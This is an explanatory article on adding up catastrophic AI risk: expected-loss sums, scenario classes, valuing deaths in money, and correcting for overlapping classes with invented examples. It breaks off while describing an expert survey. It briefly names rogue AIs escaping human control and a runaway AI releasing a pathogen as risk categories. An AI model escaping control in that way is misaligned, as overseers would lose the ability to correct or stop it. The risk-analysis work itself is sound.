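# Adding Up Catastrophic AI Risk: Scenario Classes, Total Expected Harm and Unknown Loss Distributions

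## What analysts are trying to add up

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will do harm on a very large scale, or help people to do it, for example by designing a new pathogen or bringing down a national power grid. Catastrophes of this kind have no run of past years to average, so an analyst who wants a number for the danger as a whole has to build it from parts. The usual construction is a sum. The analyst sorts the possible catastrophes into classes, estimates for each class how many events to expect in a year and how much harm one event does on average, multiplies the two figures, and adds the products. With λ for the yearly frequency of a class and Z for the size of a loss in it, the calculation is

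expected harm per year = (λ₁ × mean of Z₁) + (λ₂ × mean of Z₂) + … , with one term for each class.

"Expected" here means the statistical average over very many years like this one. For rare disasters, almost no single year is close to that average, because most years have no harm and a few have far more than the average.

### The sum for a small town

Disaster agencies do this arithmetic routinely. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Expected Annual Loss* describes the agency's method for 18 natural hazards. For each hazard, the agency multiplies the value exposed by the expected number of occurrences per year and by the share of that value that an occurrence has typically destroyed. The product of the first and third factors is the mean loss per occurrence.

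An imaginary town has $500 million of buildings beside a river. An event is one flood. A scenario is the chain of causes that leads to it, such as a week of rain, a saturated hillside and a levee that gives way. No two floods follow exactly the same chain, and nobody could estimate a frequency for each one, so the analyst groups them all into one scenario class, river floods, with a single frequency. If a flood comes once in ten years on average (λ = 0.1) and destroys an average of 1% of the buildings' value, the mean loss per flood is $5 million and the expected yearly loss is $500,000. Hailstorms are a second class. Two a year, at an average of $150,000 each, add $300,000, which brings the expected yearly loss from both hazards to $800,000.

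The same expected yearly loss can come from very different loss distributions. Severity is the size of the loss once an event has happened, and a loss distribution gives the probability of each possible severity. Suppose that nine floods in ten cost the town $1 million, while the tenth, when the levee fails, costs $41 million. The mean is still 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5. A moment of the distribution is the average of some power of the loss. The mean is the first moment, and the second is the average of the squared loss, 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 41² = 169. Subtracting the square of the mean, 25, leaves the variance, 144, which measures how widely losses scatter around the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is $12 million, more than twice the mean. A neighbouring town with equally frequent floods that each cost exactly $5 million would have the same expected yearly loss, but the variance of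 its loss per flood would be zero.

The tail is the part of the distribution that holds the largest losses. In the first town, it consists of the levee failures, which account for $4.1 million of the $5 million mean. A clerk who looks up the last eight floods has about a 43% chance of finding no levee failures. In that case, the clerk would estimate the mean at $1 million, a fifth of the true figure.

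Insurers therefore ask for more than the mean. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has its syndicates report both the mean and the "1-in-200" catastrophe loss, the yearly loss they have only a 1-in-200 chance of exceeding. The town's floods have a mean yearly loss of half a million dollars and a 1-in-200 loss of $41 million, which would bankrupt a firm that held reserves only for the mean.

### Risk as scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

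Engineers worked out the general form of such an analysis for nuclear reactors and other hazardous technology. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. They add that these scenarios are really categories, which the town's analyst would call scenario classes. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. The categories should also be mutually exclusive, so that no event falls under two of them.

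Kaplan and Garrick disliked the formula "probability times consequence" because it can treat a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal. They preferred a curve, for which the analyst ranks the scenarios by damage, adds up the probabilities starting from the worst, and plots the chance that damage will reach or exceed each level. Because an analyst is usually unsure which curve is right, they ended up using a family of curves. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes quantitative risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, still starts with the product, introducing risk as an expected value in euros per year before it moves on to the triplets.

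The objection is sound, but it limits the use of the sum more than it undermines it. The mean of a total equals the sum of the separate means, whatever the shapes of the distributions and however the hazards influence one another. No rule this simple holds for tails. An analyst therefore needs much less knowledge to calculate a total mean than a total curve, though the mean gives little information about the worst years.

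Analysts must also choose whether to count only harms or to include benefits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two international standards that differ on this point. The general risk management standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. The safety standard defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and the paper gives this definition priority for advanced AI. Total expected harm follows the safety definition, so it leaves out whatever AI might contribute to medicine or income. A large total therefore does not by itself show that AI does more harm than good.

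The meaning of "likelihood" is less obvious for an event that has never happened. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, even imagined ones, from probability, which is a degree of belief. They define the scale of probability with a lottery, so that calling something 0.632 probable means being as confident of it as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed thousand. On this view, probability is the tool for situations where data are scarce. Analysts can estimate the town's λ by counting floods, but they have to rely on judgement for the λ of an unprecedented catastrophe, and the formula does not show which method produced the number.

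### The trouble with AI

Degrees of belief still have to be about a defined outcome, and outcomes are harder to define for AI than for floods. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by comparing AI risk with drug safety. Doctors and regulators may worry that a new medicine will damage the liver. They know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it with laboratory tests and how it harms the patient, but they don't know how probable the damage is for a given treatment and dose. The same is largely true of the suspicion that JAK inhibitors, a group of anti-inflammatory drugs, raise the risk of cancer, because doctors already know a great deal about cancer once it appears. Trials and reporting systems then find cases often enough for ordinary statistics to work. *Dark Speculation* points out that medicine took more than a century to build the shared vocabularies,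 diagnostic tools and reporting rules that make this possible.

The difference between drugs and advanced AI is probably one of degree, though it is a large one. Carpenter and colleagues' list of measurable drug harms includes the epidemic that followed the spread of opioid painkillers, but being able to model an epidemic afterwards doesn't mean that analysts had listed it as a possibility beforehand. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with advanced AI, analysts cannot complete the list. Earlier writers on AI evaluation had called it difficult to anticipate all the plausible pathways to extreme harm, which Carpenter and colleagues correct to "impossible".

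Analysts who want probabilities anyway must, in consequence, simplify. They pick out pathways or outcomes that are alike enough to share a category and treat each category as a unit. Carpenter and colleagues offer four examples:

- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as interference with air, sea or ground transport;
- compromise of energy systems, such as manipulated power stations or a coordinated failure of the grid;
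- biological risks, such as the autonomous design and possible release of new pathogens;
- military escalation, such as unauthorised control of advanced weapons, nuclear arsenals included.

Each category has its own causes and may well have its own loss distribution, "whose moments, variances, and tail properties are unknown". The distributions could differ because the harms develop in different ways. Losses from a blackout grow the longer it lasts, while engineers work to restore power. The harm from a pathogen can multiply as it spreads from person to person. A seized weapon might do nothing or start a war. But knowing these mechanisms doesn't give analysts the mean loss for any category, let alone the variance.

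Two parts of the sum remain unsettled. One is the set of classes. Whether scenarios are "alike enough" to share a class is a judgement, and two careful analysts could draw the boundaries differently and end up with different terms to add. The other is the value of each term. Carpenter and colleagues borrow the compound Poisson model from insurance, in which events arrive at random at a fixed rate and each adds a random loss to the total. The expected loss from a class is then the estimated frequency times the estimated mean severity, as it was for the floods. They call the model simplistic, but note that analysts still can't use it until someone specifies the distribution of losses given that an event has occurred, which requires some idea of what could go wrong. They propose a method called dark speculation, in which teams write detailed stories of catastrophes and underwriters put numbers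 to them.

### Who wants the total

Insurers have the most direct use for an estimate of total expected harm, because they start from the expected loss when they price catastrophe cover. They already have such totals for hazards they know well. *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually* (Howard, 2026) reports the risk-modelling firm Verisk's estimate of what the industry should be ready to withstand in an average year, which is $19 billion higher than the year before. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Lloyd's Market Association's *Understanding AI Exposures* (2026) presents a survey of loss scenarios, conducted because there were no credible underwriting and claims data. According to CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*, 144 people, 94% of them underwriters, judged how viable each scenario was and how large its losses might be. They saw the highest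 potential impact in professional indemnity, which covers firms against claims of faulty advice or services. These are informed opinions about ordinary lines of business, not an estimate of catastrophic losses. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses across many industries at once.

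Governments have an interest because they may have to pay. Carpenter and colleagues expect them to need both the size and the distribution of possible losses if public money compensates victims or essential infrastructure fails. Regulators in the European Union already receive related estimates. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety part. That part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to providers of the most advanced models. They commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, estimating the probability and severity of the harm, and reporting the results to the EU's AI Office. They may proceed with a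 model only if they find each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

One of the chapter's sample formats pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, and an analyst can multiply such figures and add up the results. But the chapter also allows verbal scores such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be added. It leaves each company to describe and justify how it gets from the separate risks to the overall one. A provider could satisfy this with a total in euros, but the chapter does not require one.

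Developers, then, do much of the estimating themselves. They have their own reasons to do so, since Carpenter and colleagues include legal, operational and reputational exposure among the things a firm must assess. But *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that public attempts at risk estimation had been largely limited to measuring what models can do. A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, much as the height of a river is an input to a flood estimate. It isn't expressed in units of harm, and it leaves out who might misuse the capability, against which target and by what route. Touzet and colleagues want risk models to cover the whole causal chain from hazard to harm, with estimates of likelihood and severity. In one arrangement they sketch, developers would build these models, independent experts would audit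 them, and regulators would compare the results with limits that society had set in advance.

An analyst first chooses a common unit, since deaths, euros and lost years of democratic government can't be added directly. The analyst then defines scenario classes so that no event is counted twice, searches for missing scenarios, and adds a residual class for any catastrophe still not listed. After estimating a frequency for each class, the analyst can write out the sum, allow for links between classes, and see how much the answer depends on the loss distributions. Nobody has observed these distributions, and they may have heavy tails, in which the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows. The analyst can borrow some of them from older hazards. Someone then has to decide what to do while the distributions' moments remain unknown, and someone, preferably a different person, has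 to test the estimate.

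## Choosing a unit in which different harms can be added

The flood-prone town could add its hazards because floods and hailstorms both destroy buildings, and buildings have prices. AI catastrophes would cause several kinds of harm. A national blackout costs businesses billions and kills some hospital patients, a released pathogen may kill thousands without damaging any buildings, and a rigged election might cause neither deaths nor financial losses. Multiplying frequency by mean severity then gives dollars per year for one class and deaths per year for another, and adding them requires deciding how many dollars a death counts for.

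The same problem arises within a single class. One pathogen release may kill 300 people while another kills nobody but closes ports for a month, and the class has a mean severity only if analysts can average these losses. The outcomes that Carpenter and colleagues group together must therefore be "sufficiently commensurable", meaning that one scale can measure them all. In practice, their proposal uses money as that scale.

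### What each unit leaves out

Money is a suitable unit for an insurer, whose contracts pay out in money. But a total of economic losses can miss an enormous disaster. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) points out that the Spanish flu of 1918–19 killed about 4 to 5% of the people of Europe and the United States but had a minimal effect on GDP and on survivors' consumption.

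A count of deaths requires no prices and means the same in every country, but it leaves out all other harm. A blackout that kills 40 people and bankrupts a thousand firms would count the same as a coach crash that kills 40.

Ordered severity levels can cover harms that nobody has priced. MIT FutureTech defined five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for an expert survey of AI risks by MIT and the University of Queensland. They apply to ten kinds of harm, including deaths, property damage, and damage to privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. But the levels don't measure how much worse one level is than another. An event at level 1 and an event at level 5 average level 3, and so do two events at level 3. On the property damage scale, the first pair destroys at least $100 billion and the second at most $200 million. (Damage between $10 billion and $100 billion has no level.) When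 an event could cause several kinds of harm, the experts also had to use the highest level that applied, so an event that killed two million people and ended democracy worldwide would get the same rating as one that destroyed $100 billion of property and hurt nobody.

An analyst can also keep separate totals for different harms, such as deaths and dollar losses. This loses no information, but it doesn't rank two scenario classes when one causes more deaths and the other causes larger dollar losses.

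### A price for small risks of death

The usual way to convert deaths into money is to use the value of a statistical life (VSL). Economists infer it from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their chance of dying, not from a price put on any particular person's life. If 100,000 people each pay $142 for a safety measure that lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they spend $14.2 million in total, and the measure saves one of them on average. The VSL is then $14.2 million, which is the figure the US Department of Transportation gives for analyses with 2025 as the base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

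Martin and Pindyck give the general formula. Let w be a person's wealth, p the probability of death, u(w) the person's wellbeing if alive and v(w) the value of the same wealth if the person dies and others inherit it. Then

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)].

The numerator is the wellbeing that death would take away, and the denominator is the average benefit of one more dollar, so the ratio is in dollars. Richer people have more wellbeing to lose and benefit less from an extra dollar, so the VSL rises with wealth. An analyst who applied each country's own VSL to a worldwide catastrophe would count a death in a rich country as several deaths in a poor one. Martin and Pindyck avoid this by assuming that everyone consumes the same amount.

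Martin and Pindyck report that most estimates of the VSL fall between 3 and 10 times lifetime income or consumption, with an average of about 7, or roughly $11 million for an American in 2017. But one study of soldiers' decisions to re-enlist implied only $3 million to $4 million. Agencies also make choices they could not settle with wage data. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission gave children twice the adult VSL in 2024, up to about $26 million, and withdrew the doubling in February 2026.

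### Exchange rates in laws and surveys

Definitions of catastrophe often pair a number of deaths with a sum of money, which implies an exchange rate. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the two thresholds are equally grave, each person killed or seriously injured corresponds to $20 million. The implied figure for a death is at least that high, because 51 serious injuries without any deaths would also meet the threshold, and death is presumably worse than injury.

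The implied rate changed as the bills were revised. An earlier version of California's bill, which the California Assembly analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people or the same $1 billion, which works out to $10 million per person. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally set its threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's final figures. It also excludes a fall in share value from property damage, so even the dollar threshold depends on a rule about which losses count. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in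 July with a law that mirrors the other two, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

The expert survey used a much lower rate. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives more than one million deaths, or more than $100 billion in damage, as examples of catastrophic harm. These figures imply a rate of $100,000 per death, 1/200 of the Californian figure. The rate also varies within the survey's table. It is $1 million per death at the start of level 3 (one death or $1 million in damage) and level 4 (100 deaths or $100 million), but falls to $100,000 at the start of level 5.

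Legislators set their thresholds to decide when legal duties should apply, and the survey's designers seem to have wanted round numbers. Neither group claimed that reaching its death threshold was as bad as reaching its money threshold. But an analyst who uses either definition as a unit, for example by reporting "0.02 catastrophes a year", treats an event just over the death threshold and an event just over the money threshold as the same amount of harm. SB 53 does not supply another unit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that SB 53, like the EU's rules, largely leaves the method of assessment undefined.

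### How the rate reverses a ranking

In an invented example with two scenario classes, grid failures happen 0.02 times a year, and each causes $50 billion of damage and 500 deaths on average. Pathogen releases happen 0.001 times a year, and each causes $20 billion of damage and 200,000 deaths on average. Multiplying these averages by the frequencies gives $1 billion and 10 deaths a year for grid failures, and $20 million and 200 deaths a year for pathogen releases.

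| Dollars per death | Grid failures, per year | Pathogen releases, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.00 billion | $0.04 billion | $1.04 billion |
| $4 million | $1.04 billion | $0.82 billion | $1.86 billion |
| $14.2 million | $1.14 billion | $2.86 billion | $4.00 billion |
| $20 million | $1.20 billion | $4.02 billion | $5.22 billion |

Grid failures are 25 times as bad as pathogen releases at the survey's rate, but less than a third as bad at California's rate. The frequencies and physical losses are the same in every row.

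The two classes are equally harmful at about $5.2 million per death, the rate at which the 190 extra deaths from pathogens equal the $980 million of extra damage from grid failures. This rate is within the range of published VSL estimates, above the estimate from soldiers' re-enlistment and below the Department of Transportation's. Two analysts could therefore reject the survey's rate as absurdly low, rely on evidence of how people trade money against risk, and still disagree about which class is worse.

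### Lost lives as lost consumption

Multiplying deaths by a fixed sum treats every dollar as equally valuable, however much people have already lost. Martin and Pindyck instead convert both deaths and economic losses into lost welfare, which they express as a share of consumption (what people spend on living). In their model, a dollar matters more to people who have become poorer, and the parameter η sets how much more. If η = 2, a person whose consumption has halved benefits four times as much from an extra dollar as before.

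They begin with one death, and look for the fall in consumption that would do a living person as much harm as the VSL implies that death does. With a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption and η = 2, the answer is a fall of 88%. Then they spread the harm over the population. If a catastrophe kills a share φ of the people, and s is the VSL as a multiple of lifetime consumption, the equally bad cut in everybody's consumption is

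1 − [1 + s × φ × (η − 1)]^(1/(1 − η)).

A pandemic that kills 5% of the population, roughly the toll of the Spanish flu, comes out as bad as a 26% cut in consumption for everyone. If 10% die, the equivalent cut is 41%.

From this they calculate willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to eliminate a threat. In their lower-risk setting, a pandemic happens once in 50 years on average and kills about 4% of people, while an economic slump happens about every 13 years and cuts consumption by 12%. With η = 3, society would give up about 10% of its consumption to end pandemics and 23% to end slumps. The pandemic figure depends heavily on the VSL, and roughly halves when s is lowered from 7 to 3. Martin and Pindyck concede that adding up individual VSLs overstates what a society would pay when very many lives are at stake. Even with s at 2 or 3,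 their estimates for ending pandemics are 4 to 9% of consumption across their settings, far more than governments spend on preventing pandemics.

Willingness to pay can't be added across threats the way expected dollar losses can. Martin and Pindyck prove that society would pay less to remove both threats together than the sum of what it would pay to remove each alone, even if the threats strike independently. In the setting above, their formulas give about 29% for removing both, compared with 33% for the sum of the separate figures. The combined figure is lower because each threat makes the other worse. People who might be impoverished by a slump have more to fear from any further loss, and this accounts for about 40% of what they would pay to end pandemics. The effect matters for catastrophes, but it fades for losses that are small relative to a country's income, which can be added in dollars.

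### Institutions and extinction

Analysts can estimate the value of lowering a risk of death from the wages people accept for dangerous jobs, but no market provides similar evidence for the value of democratic institutions. They can price some consequences of losing those institutions, such as lower incomes or deaths from repression, but a dictatorship that kept the economy growing and killed few people would then count as nearly harmless. They could also survey people about what they would pay to avoid a dictatorship, though many of those who would have to live under it are not yet born. SB 53 doesn't price political harm, and its definition covers a rigged election only if it also leads to enough deaths, injuries or property damage. MIT FutureTech's table does include political harm, and puts "authoritarian takeover" at level 4, the level for property damage of $100 million to $10 billion.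 Hardly anyone would accept $10 billion as the price of a country's democracy, but the placement does little harm as long as nobody converts the levels into money.

The VSL cannot value the death toll of extinction. It measures what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, and Martin and Pindyck warn that it does not measure what they would pay to avoid certain death. They write that this amount might be much higher than the VSL, but a study they cite found it was much lower, $447,000 against a VSL of $8.4 million. The low figure makes some sense, because people cannot pay more than they have. Adding up the VSL across a whole population also gives impossible totals. At the VSLs that US agencies use, the lives of all Americans come to about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years.

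Their consumption method works no better here, though they don't offer it for this purpose. If φ = 1, everyone dies, and the formula with s = 7 and η = 2 makes extinction as bad as an 88% cut in everyone's consumption. Most people would surely prefer a world of very poor survivors to an empty one. The formula goes wrong because it gives some value to the wealth the dead leave behind, even though nobody is left to inherit it after extinction.

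The total also depends on whether it counts people who would never be born. Martin and Pindyck know of no consensus on the social value of more or fewer people. If only the living count, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction adds about 8,000 expected deaths a year. If future generations count as well, the figure could be many times larger and could far exceed every other class. No data on AI would help to choose between the two. The survey's table doesn't require this choice because it puts a million deaths and extinction in the same top level, but that hides an 8,000-fold difference even among people now alive. It seems better to list extinction separately and give its probability without putting a price on it.

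### Whether to convert at all

An analyst could reasonably report different harms separately instead of converting them to a single unit. For the two invented classes, that would mean reporting 210 expected deaths and $1.02 billion of expected damage a year. Readers could then apply whatever exchange rate they thought right. They couldn't do that if they saw only a total of $5.22 billion, because they couldn't separate the deaths from the damage. Some people also object to conversion on moral grounds. They hold that no correct exchange rate exists, because money can't substitute for a life or for self-government.

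The standard reply is that every decision between different harms converts them into a common unit. Suppose a government can afford to prevent either grid failures or pathogen releases, at the same cost and with the same success. If it chooses the grid based on these figures, it has valued a death at less than $5.2 million, whether or not any official calculated that value.

This argument doesn't show that an estimate has to contain a rate, though it is right about decisions. The government's choice shows only whether its rate was above or below $5.2 million, and its next choice may imply an incompatible rate, much as California's implied rate doubled between drafts of one bill. Some choices need no rate. If grid failures caused more deaths as well as more damage, they would be worse whatever the rate. A regulator can also set separate limits on the chance of losing more than a stated number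 of lives and the chance of losing more than a stated amount of money.

The analyst often isn't the decision-maker. In that case, the analyst can keep deaths, dollars and unpriced harms in separate columns until the last step, then publish the conversion along with the dollar value per death at which the ranking changes. Officials who prefer to protect the grid would then have to defend valuing a death at less than $5.2 million.

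## Dividing scenarios into classes that do not overlap

With a unit chosen, the analyst can sort scenarios into classes. Kaplan and Garrick wanted such categories to be mutually exclusive, and the reason is arithmetical. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next large AI-assisted attack on a country will stop its trains and a 20% chance that it will cut its power. The chance that it will do one or the other is 50% only if no attack can do both. If there is a 10% chance that it will do both, the answer is 40%, because the sum counts those attacks twice. In general,

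P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Two classes are disjoint when no event can belong to both, which makes the last term zero. Mathematicians extend the rule to lists of any length, even infinite ones, and call it countable additivity. If no two events on the list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues cite Patrick Billingsley's textbook for the view that every probability measure presupposes countable additivity, and note that some theorists, such as Bruno de Finetti, disagree. De Finetti objected to the rule for infinite lists, so his objection doesn't apply to an analyst with four classes, or 24.

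The same rule applies to frequencies. If attacks on transport and attacks on power are separate terms in the sum, an attack that hits both raises both frequencies, and its loss enters the total twice.

Carpenter and colleagues add that events must be "articulable", meaning that someone can describe them precisely enough to tell whether one has happened. In their opening example, a US terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. That description is precise enough, but it excludes even a bomb one street away. The scenario therefore has almost no chance of happening, and an analyst has to widen it into a class, such as radioactive car bombs in large American cities.

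Classes are more often too vague. "Military escalation", one of Carpenter and colleagues' four examples, covers unauthorised control of advanced weapons. It is unclear whether this includes an officer who lets an AI system pick a target against orders, or a hacked drone that never fires. Two analysts who decide differently will estimate the frequencies of different events, and neither can tell whether the class overlaps with another. Analysts also need to decide how much AI involvement counts, since attackers may use a chatbot only to translate their emails. An analyst can test the wording by giving the same twenty written stories to two colleagues and comparing how they sort them.

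### Cause, pathway, attack or outcome

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the risks by cause: intentional for malicious use, accidental for organizational risks, structural for an AI race between companies or states, and internal to the system for rogue AIs, which escape human control. Their own examples show that these classes overlap. Criminals may steal a model from a careless developer, which is an organizational risk, and then use it to design a pathogen, which is malicious use. Others may deliberately release an AI agent that nobody controls, which combines malicious use with rogue AI. Some overlap is nearly unavoidable because a disaster usually has several causes. It matters little for the paper's purpose of finding places to intervene, because a catastrophe with three causes offers three chances to prevent it. But a sum of expected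 harm should count that catastrophe only once.

A pathway is the series of steps from a hazard to a harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps pathways for six kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. In the CBRN pathway, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. But pathways can merge, as when hackers open the valves of a chemical plant and the cyber pathway leads to a chemical release.

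Chin also describes each risk on seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether a human or an AI causes it. These dimensions settle some doubtful cases. Chin characterises the chemical and biological class as intentional and human, so a pathogen released by a runaway AI system would belong under loss of control. The options for the seven dimensions give 192 combinations, which would be disjoint classes if every event had a single value on each dimension. Chin doesn't propose using them this way, and marks a dimension as "variable" where it isn't specifically relevant to a risk. Chin describes the categorization as "fairly subjective" in a review of earlier schemes, one of which sorts risks by who is accountable.

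*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a grid developed at the organisation SaferAI. Each cell combines an actor, a target and a vector, or type of attack. For cyberattacks, there are 560 combinations, with five levels of actor, from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states, and targets that include health care and financial services. The team then discards implausible cells, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. It picks a small set from the rest that reflects past attacks and the ways AI helps attackers, along with a few novel scenarios.

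The grid's cells can overlap because an attack can have more than one actor, target or vector. For example, malicious software can spread from a hospital to a bank, and a state can hire criminals. Adding up only representative scenarios can also undercount harm, because it leaves out attacks in every other cell unless each chosen scenario's frequency includes those in neighbouring cells. The grid covers only scenarios with an attacker. Murray and colleagues intend their wider method to cover loss of control as well, but they don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

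Scenarios can be divided by outcome according to what is harmed or how much. Classes based on what is harmed overlap whenever one event does several kinds of harm. Carpenter and colleagues' four examples are partly based on what is harmed, and an AI-run attack on a power grid fits two of them. It compromises an energy system, and it disrupts critical infrastructure, since the grid is itself infrastructure and trains and airports need electricity. Carpenter and colleagues say in a footnote that such groups must "ultimately be disjoint" before anyone can aggregate them.

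Classes based on the size of the loss never overlap, because once all harm is measured in one unit, each event has one total and falls into one bracket. But a bracket such as "$10 billion to $100 billion" groups blackouts, epidemics and market crashes together, so the analyst has no common mechanism from which to estimate how often such events happen.

### Repairing an overlap

Suppose that AI-assisted attacks stop a country's transport 0.06 times a year and cut its power 0.05 times a year, and that both figures include 0.02 attacks a year that do both. Attacks that only stop transport cost $5 billion on average, those that only cut power cost $10 billion, and those that do both cost $50 billion. The correct total is 0.04 × 5 + 0.03 × 10 + 0.02 × 50 = $1.5 billion a year. An analyst who adds the two classes counts the attacks that do both twice and gets $2.5 billion. The overlap inflates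 the frequency by 22% but the expected harm by 67%. This gap is probably typical, because an event that fits several classes tends to break several things.

One way to remove the overlap is to assign each event to its first cause, here the first system to fail. Suppose three-quarters of the double failures begin with a loss of power that halts the trains, and the rest begin in transport, for example with a blocked port that cuts off fuel to power stations. Each class then has 0.045 events a year. This rule suits an analyst who wants to know where prevention would help. But the analyst has to stipulate where the causal chain begins, because the first failure has earlier causes. For example, the power might have failed because someone stole a model from a company that had neglected its security in a hurry.

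The analyst can avoid that question by setting a priority order for the classes and putting each event in the highest-ranked class it fits. If power ranks first, every double failure counts as a power failure.

Alternatively, the analyst can make the overlap a separate class. The table gives events per year and expected yearly harm under each rule.

| Rule | Transport | Power | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
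| No repair | 0.06; $1.2 billion | 0.05; $1.3 billion | – | 0.11; $2.5 billion |
| First system to fail | 0.045; $0.45 billion | 0.045; $1.05 billion | – | 0.09; $1.5 billion |
| Priority to power | 0.04; $0.2 billion | 0.05; $1.3 billion | – | 0.09; $1.5 billion |
| Priority to transport | 0.06; $1.2 billion | 0.03; $0.3 billion | – | 0.09; $1.5 billion |
| Separate class | 0.04; $0.2 billion | 0.03; $0.3 billion | 0.02; $1.0 billion | 0.09; $1.5 billion |

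Every repair gives the same total, but the figures for single classes depend on the rule. Power attacks look more than six times as harmful as transport attacks under one priority order and a quarter as harmful under the other. If an official divided a budget according to these figures, the split would depend on the analyst's choice of order. Making the overlap its own class avoids this, and in this example it also shows that double failures account for most of the harm. But the number of classes quickly becomes unmanageable. Four classes that can all overlap split into as many as 15, and 24 classes into more than 16 million. A reasonable compromise is to create separate classes for the few overlaps that carry large losses and publish a priority order for the rest.

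### Events and whole futures

If classes of events do not overlap, an analyst can add their frequencies and expected harm, but not necessarily their probabilities over a period, because events from different classes can happen in the same period. For example, grid failures and pathogen releases can be defined so that no event counts as both, yet both kinds of event can happen before 2030. To get probabilities that add up, the analyst has to classify whole futures, where a future is everything that happens in the period.

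Suppose there is an 80% chance of a future with neither grid failures nor pathogen releases, 12% of one with grid failures only, 5% of one with pathogen releases only, and 3% of one with both. These four classes do not overlap and cover every possibility, so their probabilities sum to 100%. The chance of at least one grid failure is 15%, and the chance of at least one pathogen release is 8%. Those two figures sum to 23%, although the chance of either kind of catastrophe is 20%.

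Futures with both catastrophes cause no error in expected harm, because the second catastrophe does further damage that the total should include. Counting both is a mistake only when estimating the probability that at least one catastrophe will happen, while counting the same event twice is always a mistake.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of the catastrophes they outline are mutually incompatible. Humanity can't both go extinct and live under a permanent dictatorship, so if extinction has a 1% chance and permanent dictatorship a 2% chance, the chance of either is 3%. Such outcomes fit poorly into a list of yearly frequencies because neither can happen twice.

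### Bounds when the overlap is unknown

If analysts know how much the classes overlap, they can correct the sum by inclusion-exclusion, the general form of the rule for A and B. For three classes, they add the three separate probabilities, subtract the probability of each pair occurring together, and add back the probability of all three occurring together, because subtracting the pairs removed it once too often. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of classes. Eighteen classes have 153 pairs, and the full formula has 262,143 terms.

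Without any of these terms, the analyst can still state limits:

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the probabilities (or 100%, if the sum is greater).

The lower limit holds because "at least one" includes the most likely case. It is exact when every other case happens only together with that one. The upper limit holds because overlap can only make the total smaller than the sum, and it is exact when no two cases can happen together. The same limits apply to frequencies and expected losses, except that these are not capped at 100%. In the invented example, even if nothing is known about the double failures, the total frequency is between 0.06 and 0.11 a year and the expected harm is between $1.3 billion and $2.5 billion.

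### A survey whose figures do not add

These limits are needed for the expert survey whose severity scale implied $100,000 per death. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 finished all three. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and may revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those in which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

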